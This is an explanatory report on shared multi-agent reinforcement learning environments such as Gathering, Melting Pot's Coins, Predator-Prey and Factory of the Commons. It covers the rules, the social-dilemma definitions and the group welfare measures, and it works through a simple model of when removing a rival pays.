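# Shared multi-agent environments in which one agent's actions cut the rewards of others

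## What are these shared environments, and how do agents learn in them?

A shared multi-agent environment is a simulated world, usually a small grid, in which several agents act at the same time and draw on the same resources. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Because the agents share one supply, one agent's actions can change the others' rewards. Many of these worlds also give agents a way to attack directly, such as a beam that knocks a rival out of play. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several agents that learn by trial and error in one environment, use these worlds to find out when an agent that pursues only its own reward benefits from harming others. Whether agents become aggressive during learning depends largely on the rules of the environment, since researchers do not program aggression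 in.

The standard example is Gathering, a two-agent game that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

### The rules of Gathering

Two agents move around a grid that contains apples. An agent that collects an apple receives a reward of 1, and the apple disappears for a set number of steps before it returns to the same spot. At each step, an agent has eight possible actions: move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits from the beam "tag" the other agent and remove it from play for a set time. Tagging brings neither agent a reward or penalty, but the tagged agent cannot collect apples while it is away, so the only possible motive for firing is competition over apples.

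The two waiting times are the main settings. A long wait for new apples makes them scarce, and a long removal time gives the shooter more time alone with them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, for instance, Gallego (2026) set both to 25 steps in a version with ten agents.

An episode is one complete play of the game. In Gathering, it lasts 1,000 steps, after which everything resets. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode. An agent can see 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side but nothing behind it, so it has only partial observation of the grid. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) explain in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that under partial observation, an agent must behave the same way in two situations that look the same to it, even when the best action differs. In Gathering, when an agent sees no rival, the rival may be out of play or standing right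 behind it.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward, with later rewards counting for less. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 25 steps away counts as 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, of an apple now, and one 100 steps away as about 0.37. With a factor of 0.9, the apple 25 steps away would count as only 0.07. The discount factor matters a good deal for the beam, since tagging a rival brings no immediate reward and can only help through apples collected while the rival is gone.

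The mathematical model behind all this is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of

- a number of agents, $N$;
- a set of states, where a state holds everything that bears on what happens next (in Gathering, the positions of the agents and apples, but also the hits so far and the time left on every wait);
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the actions of all the agents together;
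- a reward function for each agent, which likewise depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

Partial observation adds a function that gives each agent its own limited view of the state. Agent $i$ tries to make its expected discounted reward as large as possible:

$$V_i=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward agent $i$ receives at step $t$, which depends on the state and all the agents' actions at that step. Rewards do not have to sum to zero. Two agents in Gathering can both do well or both do badly, unlike opponents in a pure contest such as chess.

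### Learning independently

Leibo and colleagues gave each agent a deep Q-network, a small neural network that takes in an observation $o$ and puts out, for each action $a$, an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the discounted reward to come. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With probability $\epsilon$ it acts at random instead, so that it goes on trying things, and $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.1 in the course of training. When an action brings reward $r$ and leads to a new observation $o'$, the estimate for that action moves part of the way towards what the experience suggests:

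$$Q(o,a)\leftarrow Q(o,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o',a')-Q(o,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. An action that earns no immediate reward can still have its estimate rise. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1, the rival has already taken one hit, and the agent's estimate for firing again is 3. The agent fires and the rival drops out. The reward is 0, but the best estimate in the new situation is 5, because nobody else is after the apples. The estimate for firing rises to 3 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 5 − 3) = 3.195. Over many repetitions, the value of having the apples to itself raises the agent's estimates for the second hit, then the first, then the turn that lined up the shot. If apples are so plentiful that the rival's absence makes no difference, firing wastes a step.

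In independent learning, each agent runs this procedure on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. A major advantage of this approach is that it stays simple as the group grows. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 possible joint actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but an independent learner compares only its own five.

The update rule assumes that an agent's environment behaves the same way throughout training, which is false when its co-players are also learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who always picks rock. Paper is the best reply, but only until that player learns to stop. The same observation and action can therefore lead to different rewards at different stages of training. Leibo and colleagues knowingly accepted this because they wanted to learn what social effects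 follow when agents use a given learning rule, rather than find the best way to play.

An independent learner does not model its rival as something that learns, so it cannot work out that tagging a rival now might make that rival more timid in later episodes. If tagging does have this effect, the learner benefits without having planned it.

The approach is still a standard baseline. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such environments, using independent PPO, a newer algorithm that adjusts the policy itself in small steps. They used both individual rewards and a common reward shared by all the agents. Under a common reward, an agent can hardly profit from attacking another, because its own reward falls along with the victim's, so the question of profitable harm mainly concerns agents with individual rewards.

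### Social dilemmas, from single moves to whole policies

A game is a social dilemma if all players would do better by cooperating but each has some reason not to. Competition for apples alone does not meet that definition. The classic case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes a version in which two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years.

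Game theorists give the four outcomes letters. $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation and $P$ the "punishment" that results from mutual defection (the name is a convention, and nobody need be punishing anybody). $T$ is the temptation payoff, for defecting against a cooperator, and $S$ the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector. A two-player game is a social dilemma when

1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
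2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
3. $2R > T + S$: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. $T > R$, or $P > S$, or both.

The fourth condition holds the two motives for defecting. Greed is $T > R$: exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating with it. Fear is $P > S$: against a defector, it is better to defect too. Both words refer to differences between payoffs and to nothing else. The article *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly excludes any reading of them as feelings. Three textbook games, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, show how the motives can come apart:

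| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating is a single move in these games, but Gathering has no such move. An agent makes up to a thousand choices among eight actions, and one shot of the beam is hardly enough to tell whether it is cooperating. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels to whole policies. They measured each policy's aggressiveness, which varies by degree, as the number of beam shots divided by the time for which both agents were in play. They then used two thresholds to sort the policies. Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 0.02 and 0.10. A policy that fires 10 times in 900 shared steps scores 0.011 and counts as cooperating, one that fires 180 times scores 0.20 and counts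 as defecting, and one that fires 45 times scores 0.05 and counts as neither.

The next step is to play the policies against each other: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each. The average returns give $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. A Markov game, together with its two sets of policies, is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these four averages satisfy the inequalities above. In Gathering, greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take all the apples, and fear is the danger of being the one removed. Fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

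Whether a game meets the definition depends on which policies are put in the two sets, and a count of shots doesn't show whether they hit. In the Gathering experiments, Leibo and colleagues actually sorted policies by the environment they were trained in. Policies from environments with plentiful apples and short removal times served as the cooperators, and policies from environments with scarce apples and long removal times served as the defectors. This shortcut is sensible, but the two sets may also differ in habits other than their use of the beam.

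For more than two players the four letters no longer suffice. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced them with two curves: $R_c(\ell)$, the average payoff of the cooperators when there are $\ell$ of them, and $R_d(\ell)$, the average payoff of the defectors in the same group. The conditions carry over, apart from the one about taking turns:

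- $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$: cooperation by all beats defection by all.
- $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$: cooperation by all beats being exploited. (With no cooperators there is nobody to average over, so the natural reading of $R_c(0)$ is the payoff of a lone cooperator.)
- Fear means that $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ when the number of cooperators $i$ is small, greed that the same holds when it is large. At least one must hold.

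A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the choice from one agent's point of view. If three of its four co-players cooperate, the agent can also cooperate and receive $R_c(4)$, or defect and receive $R_d(3)$. This is still the working definition, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to environments in which the agents are large language models.

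### Four measures of how a group fares

With a single learner, a rising return means that learning is going well. In a group, one agent's return may rise because another's has collapsed. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, where twelve agents harvest apples that can run out for good, and they proposed four measures for the group as a whole. Write $G_i$ for agent $i$'s return, $H$ for the number of steps in the episode, $\bar t_i$ for the average step at which agent $i$ collects a reward, and $d_i$ for the number of steps it spends out of play. For one episode,

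$$\text{Efficiency}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i}G_i \qquad \text{Equality}=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lvert G_i-G_j\rvert}{2N\sum_{i}G_i}$$

$$\text{Sustainability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bar t_i \qquad \text{Peace}=\frac{NH-\sum_{i}d_i}{H}$$

and the reported efficiency, sustainability and peace are averages over episodes.

In a ten-step episode with two agents, agent A collects six apples, at steps 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, for an average step of 5. Agent B collects two, at steps 2 and 4, for an average step of 3, and is then tagged and spends four steps out of play. Efficiency is 8/10 = 0.8 apples per step. Equality counts the difference of 4 apples once in each direction, giving 1 − 8/(2 × 2 × 8) = 0.75. Sustainability is (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Peace is (20 − 4)/10 = 1.6, so on average 1.6 of the two agents were in play.

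The measures need to be read with some care. Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula divides by the length of the episode, so the figure tends to grow with the size of the group. When one agent takes everything, equality falls to $1/N$ rather than zero, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. Equality can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when rewards can be negative. Gallego reports an average equality of −3.06 for one set of runs in Cleanup, a game in which cleaning a river reduces the cleaner's reward. Sustainability measures when agents collect rewards, not how much they collect. In Gallego's version of Gathering, a simple Q-learner scored 508 on sustainability with an efficiency of 0.77, while the best programs written by a language model scored about 503 with an efficiency of 4.59. Peace falls by the same amount for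 every step an agent spends out of play, whatever the reason it was tagged.

### Three kinds of harm

The reason for the tag matters because the same two hits can be profitable harm, punishment, or harm at a net loss. Suppose the attacker loses two apples' worth of collecting time while lining up the shots. If it then collects five extra apples because the rival is gone, it comes out three ahead, and the harm is profitable. If the absence brings no extra apples, but the rival had been raiding the attacker's patch and afterwards stays away, which is worth six apples later on, the attacker has punished the rival and gained four apples by it. If the attacker gets neither benefit, it has harmed its rival and lost two apples.

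Biologists have worked on these distinctions for longer than computer scientists, though they measure gains and losses in surviving offspring rather than reward. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, reserve the word spite for harm that leaves the attacker itself worse off, and class harm that benefits the attacker as selfish. They argue that earlier models confused the two by leaving out some of the attacker's benefits. For example, an animal that holds a larger territory than it needs spends effort doing so, but shutting others out also reduces the competition that its own offspring face. The behaviour is selfish, and looks spiteful only if that benefit is ignored. The benefit is largest in small populations, where the attacker makes up a larger share of those who gain. An observer could make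 the same mistake in Gathering by counting the apples an agent gives up to chase and tag a rival, but not any apples it gains as a result.

Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, start from an older definition in which one individual cheats and so lowers another's payoff, the victim accepts a temporary loss in order to harm the cheat, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively, to the punisher's eventual gain. By this definition, a tag is punishment only if it responds to an earlier wrong and changes the target's later behaviour. Raihani and Bshary also doubt that people who accept a loss to harm others mostly want to improve their behaviour. They argue that the aim is often to catch up with the target or pull ahead of it. Suppose an attacker loses one apple by attacking and its only rival loses three. The attacker's own reward falls by one, but its relative payoff, which is its own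 reward minus the average of its co-players', rises by two. Agents in Gathering learn only from their own reward, so for them the attack is a loss, whereas an agent whose reward included its lead over others would have a reason to attack.

Animals rarely harm others at a loss to themselves, but humans do so surprisingly often, according to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*. Where evolution favours this behaviour, it harms non-relatives and helps the attacker's relatives. Independent learners with individual rewards have no relatives to help, so when they harm others at a loss, poor estimates or chance are more likely causes. Chance alone accounts for a fair amount of firing during training. With $\epsilon$ at its final value of 0.1 and eight actions to choose from, an agent that stays in play for a whole episode fires the beam at random about twelve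 times.

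## In what ways can one agent lower another's reward?

In Gathering, an agent can use a beam to keep a rival away from the apples for a while. Other environments add four more ways to lower a co-player's reward. An agent can subtract points directly from the co-player's score, block its way, take what it would have taken, or destroy a resource it needs. The attacker's gain varies a great deal between these methods. For example, removing a rival leaves its apples for others to collect, but nobody receives the points subtracted from a rival's score.

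Many of the clearest examples come from Melting Pot, a suite of small multi-agent worlds. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) more than doubled its size and described the rules of each world.

### How Melting Pot tests agents

A Melting Pot substrate is an environment's map, objects and rules, without the agents. Researchers can train agents on a substrate in any way they like. For the test, they put some of the trained agents, called the focal population, into the same substrate with a background population of pre-trained agents that the focal agents have never encountered. The substrate and the background population together make a scenario. The focal agents are the majority in a resident scenario and the minority in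 a visitor scenario. They do not learn further during the test.

The 2021 paper also includes a "universalization" test, in which copies of one trained policy control every player. The test can reveal that a policy does well by attacking peaceful strangers but badly when the other players attack too.

The main score is the average return of the focal agents. If $F$ is the set of $m$ focal agents and $G_i$ is agent $i$'s return,

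$$\text{Focal score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in F}G_i$$

This average excludes the background agents' returns, so a focal agent can raise its score by harming them. The effect can be large in Coins, a two-agent game.

### Coins

Two agents collect coins in a room. Each new coin is equally likely to have either agent's colour. An agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

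Suppose 100 coins of each colour appear and the agents evenly split any coins they both want. If both collect only their own colour, each earns 100. If both ignore colour, each collects 100 coins but loses 2 points for each of the 50 coins of its colour that the other takes, so it ends with 0. If only one ignores colour, it earns 150, while its partner collects 50 coins but loses 100 points, ending with −50. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed and fear both equal 50.

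In one scenario, the background agent collects only items of its own colour. A focal agent that ignores colour therefore scores 150 instead of 100, and the background agent's score drops from 100 to −50. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background population's average return to catch such side effects.

Three of the seven Coins scenarios reward a focal agent for collecting coins regardless of colour. In the other four, the background agent retaliates, so the focal agent does best by leaving coins of the background agent's colour alone. The harshest version reacts to a single stolen coin. It spends 50 steps in what Agapiou and colleagues call a "spiteful state", going first for coins of the focal agent's colour. If the focal agent has stopped stealing by then, the background agent ignores colour for another 50 steps before it cooperates again. The spiteful state can reduce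 the background agent's own reward, since it may pass up nearby coins of its own colour, but it still earns 1 for each coin it takes. This behaviour is closer to punishment than to spite, because it responds to an earlier theft and can make the thief stop. The researchers built this response into the background agents, so it isn't evidence that agents learn to punish one another on their own.

None of the algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate in Coins, but their scores looked good because of how the researchers rescaled them. The worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The worst agent acted at random and had a large negative return, so even a return near zero looked like success.

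In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues kept the same coin rewards. The average return was 39 with individual rewards and 164 with a common reward. Each agent collected about 101 coins of its own colour with individual rewards and 164 with a common reward. These figures imply that each agent with individual rewards also took about 62 of its partner's coins (101 + 62 − 2 × 62 = 39), while agents with a common reward took almost none.

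However, Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagram for Coins shows fear but not greed, meaning that an agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates. The arithmetic above gives the opposite result, but it is for two equally fast agents that follow simple rules, whereas Guo and colleagues measured policies from different training runs.

### Removing a rival

A removed agent loses whatever reward it would have earned while away, which may be nothing if there was little to collect. In Clean Up, one hit from the beam removes an agent for 50 steps. Removal is permanent in some substrates. In Hidden Agenda, a game of four "crewmates" against one "impostor", the impostor can freeze crewmates for the rest of the episode, and in Territory a player hit twice does not return.

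In Predator-Prey, prey earn 1 for an apple and 18 for an acorn, but they can't move during the long time it takes to eat an acorn. Predators earn reward by eating prey. More unusually, they can also eat each other, which brings no reward but removes a competitor for prey. According to the *Predator Prey* page in the documentation for meltingpot-pz, a third-party version of the suite, the attack uses stamina, which the predator needs to move quickly, and the victim returns after 200 steps.

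Whether a predator gains by eating another predator depends on how many prey are nearby. A predator can eat its target only if the prey within three squares do not outnumber the predators there, not counting exhausted animals or prey that are eating. If two predators close in on a single prey, only one can eat it, so a predator can secure the meal by eating the other predator. If there are two prey, the two predators can make a catch together, but once one has eaten the other, the survivor is outnumbered and catches nothing. Agapiou and colleagues warn of a similar problem in the Alley Hunt map, where five predators guard a bottleneck. If the predators eat each other, the prey escape more easily, so harm to one agent helps several others.

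### Subtracting from a score

A direct subtraction does not depend on how much the victim was earning, so it can push the victim's return below zero. The subtraction itself also gives the attacker nothing. In Coins, an agent is rewarded for taking the coin, and would get the same reward if its partner lost nothing.

In Boat Race, an agent can penalize its partner but does not profit from doing so. Six agents pair up to row across a river to some apples. At each step in the boat, an agent can paddle or "flail". If both paddle, the boat moves one place every three steps. If either flails, the boat has only a 10% chance of moving at each step, and a partner who is paddling loses 0.5. An agent that flails beside a paddler therefore hurts its partner and also leaves itself worse off, because it slows its own journey. But if its partner is flailing, paddling only brings the penalty, so flailing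 is the better choice. Like a Stag Hunt, the game has fear without greed, and an agent may do harm simply because it expects its partner to flail.

In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one agent hits another with the beam, both receive rewards that depend on the tokens they have gathered. In the *SocialJax* version, an agent with nearly all defect tokens receives a reward close to 5 when it interacts with an opponent with nearly all cooperate tokens, and the opponent receives close to −1. The harm depends mainly on the tokens the agents chose beforehand, so counting shots, as Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues did in Gathering, would be a poor measure of aggression here.

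Allelopathic Harvest combines subtraction with removal, since a second hit within 50 steps costs the victim 10 points and 25 steps of play.

### Getting in the way

In Factory of the Commons, three agents carry blue cubes to machines that turn the cubes into apples. The agents can also grapple with each other in three ways, which meltingpot-pz's *Factory Commons* page lists as hold, hold and shove, and hold and pull. A held agent briefly cannot move or hold anyone else, and a shove or pull moves it to another square if that square is free. Grappling earns the attacker nothing directly, and the victim can soon walk back, so the attacker has to keep using its own time to keep a rival away from the machines. According to the documentation, agents may end up shoving each other in endless loops instead of making apples.

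Blocking can also protect a resource. Agapiou and colleagues describe a scenario in which a visitor uses up the cubes. The two resident agents can shove the visitor away from the remaining cubes, which lowers its reward but keeps the supply going for the residents.

An agent can also get in the way without any special action. In Collaborative Cooking, where agents have to prepare dishes together, an agent that moved at random did better in one scenario than any of the trained agents. The background agents were competent cooks, and the trained agents interfered with them while the random agent mostly stayed out of their way. In Coop Mining, exactly two agents have to mine a piece of gold within three steps of each other to earn 8 points each. If a third joins in, nobody gets anything and the gold returns to its original state. The group can try again, but the first two agents have missed out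 on 8 points each because of one badly timed action.

Paintball uses both blocking and removal. Two teams of four paint the ground in their own colours. An agent cannot cross the other team's paint, and if opponents paint the square it is standing on, it is stuck until it repaints that square. Paint also affects shootouts, because an agent can have up to 3 units of health on its own colour, 2 on neutral ground and 1 on the enemy's. Teammates cannot hurt each other.

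In the King of the Hill version, a team controls a central area once at least 80% of it is in that team's colour. The controlling team then gains 1 per step and the other team loses 1, according to meltingpot-pz's *Paintball* page. The game is zero-sum between the teams, so one can gain only at the other's expense. It cannot be a social dilemma between them, because mutual cooperation would have to give them more reward than mutual defection, and two evenly matched teams average zero either way.

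Agapiou and colleagues trained some Paintball agents with a special reward scheme, and these agents learned to wait in the enemy base and shoot opponents as soon as they reappeared. Temporary removal can therefore have almost the same effect as permanent removal if the attacker knows where its victim will return.

### Taking and destroying

The most ordinary way for one agent to lower another's reward is to take something both could use, such as an apple, and often nobody would call this an attack. The effect is more serious if taking it also reduces the future supply, as when an agent in Commons Harvest takes the last apple in a patch and nothing grows back.

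In Factory of the Commons, agents choose between machines that preserve a resource and machines that destroy it. One kind turns a cube into an apple and a new cube, while the other turns a cube into two apples. Cubes never regenerate, so if everyone uses the two-apple machines, production soon stops.

Preserving a cube benefits the group from its third use, when it has produced three apples instead of two. A single agent gains less from preserving it. Suppose the agent gets the first apple, but each later one is equally likely to go to any of the three agents. Its expected total is then 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2 apples after four uses, and exceeds two only on the fifth. If the next agent to use the cube is certain to choose the two-apple machine, the first can expect only 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67 apples, from preserving it, so it would do better to take two apples immediately.

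Externality Mushrooms contains a form of destruction with no immediate benefit to anyone. In its test scenarios, five agents eat mushrooms of four colours:

- a red mushroom gives its eater 1;
- a green one gives 2, split equally among all the agents;
- a blue one gives 3, split among everyone except its eater;
- an orange one costs its eater 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25.

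Suppose there are 12 red mushrooms, and eating an orange one destroys three of them on average. If the five agents would have shared those three equally, each loses 0.6, and the attacker loses another 0.1 as a penalty for eating the orange mushroom, so it ends up slightly behind its co-players. But if the attacker eats only green mushrooms and the other four would have shared the red ones equally, the attacker loses only the 0.1 penalty while each of the others loses 0.75. Its payoff relative to theirs rises by 0.65.

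Even an agent that learns only from its own reward could benefit from a shortage of red mushrooms if the others then ate more green ones, since it would receive 0.4 for each green mushroom they ate. The shortage need not last, because red mushrooms have a chance to regrow whenever an agent eats a mushroom of any colour. But even without orange mushrooms, the red ones can eventually run out if every agent eats only red, because too few grow back.

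In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues changed this rule so that eating an orange mushroom takes 0.2 from every agent's reward, including the eater's. Eating one now lowers rewards directly instead of through destruction, and because all agents lose the same amount, the attacker can no longer gain a lead. Results from one version therefore do not necessarily apply to the other.

| Action | Immediate gain to attacker | Cost to attacker | Loss to victim | Can the loss be undone? | Are others affected? |
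|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: take the other's coin | 1 | None | 2 points and the coin | No | No, only two agents play |
| Predator-Prey: eat a predator | None | Stamina and a hunting partner | 200 steps of hunting | It returns, but missed prey may be gone | Prey are safer |
| Boat Race: flail beside a paddler | None | A slower boat | 0.5 and a slower boat | No | No |
| Factory of the Commons: hold and shove | None | Time | Time and position | Yes, usually soon | Can protect the cubes for others |
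| Factory of the Commons: use a two-apple machine | 2 apples | Its share of the cube's later apples | Their share of the later apples | No | Yes, all three agents |
| Externality Mushrooms: eat an orange mushroom | None | 0.1 and its share of the red mushrooms | The red mushrooms it would have eaten | Partly, through regrowth | Yes, anyone who eats red ones |
| *SocialJax* Mushrooms: eat an orange mushroom | None | 0.2 | 0.2 | No | Yes, everyone |
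| Paintball: hold the hill | 1 per step | The effort of holding it | 1 per step | Only future losses, by retaking the hill | Yes, both whole teams |

### Harm as a by-product and as a separate action

An agent in Coins can do a lot of damage without learning anything about its partner. It gains 1 from every coin, whatever the colour, and only the partner loses 2 when the agent takes a coin of the partner's colour. An independent learner therefore has no immediate reason to tell the colours apart. It may learn to do so if its partner retaliates, but otherwise it will tend to take whichever coin is closest. The same goes for the two-apple machine. In both cases, agents harm others as a by-product of collecting rewards and have to learn to avoid it.

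Shooting, shoving and eating a fellow predator are separate actions, and an agent has to try them before it can learn whether they increase its reward. As with the beam in Gathering, any benefit comes later, so it depends on scarcity, removal time and the discount factor. An agent can learn to take its partner's coin without a separate action or a delayed benefit.

The distinction also affects what researchers should count. In Coins, the useful count is how many coins of each colour an agent takes. Guo and colleagues therefore use a different measure of cooperation for each type of game in *SocialJax*, such as apples left on the map in the harvest games and stretches of river cleaned in Clean Up.

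Whether the harm comes from a separate attack or from ordinary collecting also affects how a designer can prevent it. A designer can remove a beam or penalize each shot without changing ordinary collecting. Coins has no separate attack to remove, so preventing the harm means changing the rewards for collecting coins or giving agents some way to respond when others take theirs.

### What researchers use now

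Researchers still use Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, whose repository offers more than 50 substrates and more than 256 test scenarios. For example, *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used six of the substrates, including Clean Up and Chicken, to train agents for mixed-motive games. As of May 2026, no agent did well across the whole suite, according to meltingpot-pz's *Algorithm Notes*. In a 2023 contest, 8 of the 23 teams in the final phase beat the best baseline that Agapiou and colleagues had reported. The notes caution that some high scores came from scenarios that required little cooperation, and recommend reporting the background agents' returns next to the focal score.

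*SocialJax* speeds up part of this work by running nine environments on graphics processors. A billion steps of Coins take less than three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training software. The nine include Coins, Mushrooms and three harvest games, and most come from Melting Pot. *SocialJax* lacks Predator-Prey, Factory of the Commons and Paintball, so researchers studying grappling or attacks between predators still need Melting Pot or a version of it such as meltingpot-pz.

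Other recent suites move further from the original design. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo and colleagues) hides some of the rules of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In its harvest game, for example, agents must learn which colours and stages of ripeness earn the most and which regrow fastest. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses a game called Coin Dilemma to test vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) has twenty environments without grids or pixels. Its agents choose from a continuous range of actions instead of a short list of moves, and four environments draw on historical cases of organisations that cooperated while competing.

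## When does removing a rival pay?

Removing a rival benefits the attacker if it gains more apples during the rival's absence than it gives up by attacking. The model below expresses this as a condition on the supply of apples, the removal time and the effort of tagging. It is a simplification made for this report, not a published result, and some published models of fighting over food lead to different conclusions.

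### Two agents and one supply

Two agents share a supply of $s$ apples per step, and each can collect at most $c$ per step. Apples that nobody collects do not pile up. In peace, each agent gets $\min(c, s/2)$, which is half the supply or as much as it can collect, whichever is less. An agent on its own gets $\min(c, s)$. A tag removes the rival for $T$ steps and costs the attacker $k$ steps of collecting, which it spends chasing and aiming. ($T$ now stands for the removal time, not the temptation payoff.) Tagging pays when

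$$T\left[\min(c,s)-\min(c,s/2)\right]>k\,\min(c,s/2)$$

The left side is what the attacker gains while the rival is away, and the right side is what the attacker could have collected instead of attacking.

If $s$ is at least $2c$, both agents already collect as fast as they can, so the gain from tagging is zero. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for the lack of conflict in the richest versions of Gathering, where apples come back faster than one agent can pick them up.

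If $s$ is at most $c$, one agent can collect the whole supply. Removing the rival then doubles what the attacker collects from $s/2$ to $s$, so tagging is worthwhile whenever $T$ exceeds $k$. The supply cancels out of this condition, so making apples even scarcer changes the size of the attacker's gain without affecting whether tagging is worthwhile.

In between, an agent on its own collects $c$, and tagging pays when

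$$s<\frac{2Tc}{T+k}$$

Suppose each agent can collect at most one apple every five steps ($c=0.2$), an attack takes 5 steps, and a tag removes the rival for 25 steps. Attacking then increases the attacker's total only if the supply is below $s=1/3$ apples per step. At a supply of 0.30, the attacker collects 0.15 apples per step while sharing with the rival and 0.20 while alone. It gains 25 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 1.25 apples while the rival is gone and gives up 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 during the attack, so it comes out ahead. At a supply of 0.36, it gains only 0.50 and gives up 0.90, so it loses 0.40 apples overall.

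A longer removal time raises the limit, but by less and less. The limit is 0.27 for 10 steps, 0.33 for 25 and 0.38 for 100. It never reaches 0.40, the supply at which both agents have all they can collect.

Discounting lowers the limit, because the loss comes before the gain. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the limit in the example falls only slightly, to about 0.325. With a factor of 0.9, it falls to about 0.23. An agent with that factor would never gain overall from an attack that took seven steps or more, even if the rival never came back.

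An agent gives up fewer apples by spending time aiming when apples are scarce, but a fixed penalty stays the same. If each attack also reduced the attacker's reward by half an apple, tagging would benefit the attacker only for supplies between 0.05 and 0.30. Below that range, the rival's share would be too small to make up for the penalty.

In the model in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (2013), defectors attack others for a unit of resources, and each attack carries a fixed probability of losing a unit of their own. Biologists also disagree about how food supply affects aggression. Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003) write in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context* that the theory of resource defence typically predicts the most aggression at intermediate levels of food, but their own model predicts that aggression always falls as clumps of food become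 more common.

### Larger groups share the gain

With $N$ agents, the attacker has to share the victim's apples with all the other survivors. If apples are so scarce that $N-1$ agents can collect them all, each agent gets $s/N$ in peace and $s/(N-1)$ when one rival is away. Tagging pays when

$$T\left(\frac{s}{N-1}-\frac{s}{N}\right)>k\,\frac{s}{N},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad T>k(N-1)$$

With 12 agents and a removal time of 25 steps, an attacker gains only if it gives up less than about 2.3 steps of collecting to make the attack. With three agents, the limit rises to 12.5 steps.

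Adding agents to a fixed supply therefore makes apples scarce, which gives agents a reason to attack, but it also divides the gain from removing a rival among more agents. The table uses the same $c$, $T$ and $k$ as before and a supply of 0.6 apples per step.

| Agents | Each one's income in peace | Income with one rival away | Gain | Cost | Does tagging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | No |
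| 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Breaks even |
| 7 | 0.086 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.43 | No |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.25 | No |

Economists found the sharing effect in contests, where people compete for a prize and can either improve their own performance or damage a rival's. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, because an attack on one lobbyist also helps all the others. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, explained that extra effort helps a contestant against every rival, while sabotage helps only against the rival it damages. Effort therefore becomes more attractive relative to sabotage as the number of rivals grows.

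There is little experimental evidence. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite one experiment in which the number of contestants did not affect the amount of sabotage, but each act of sabotage in that experiment damaged all the rivals at once, so no rival was left unharmed to benefit from it.

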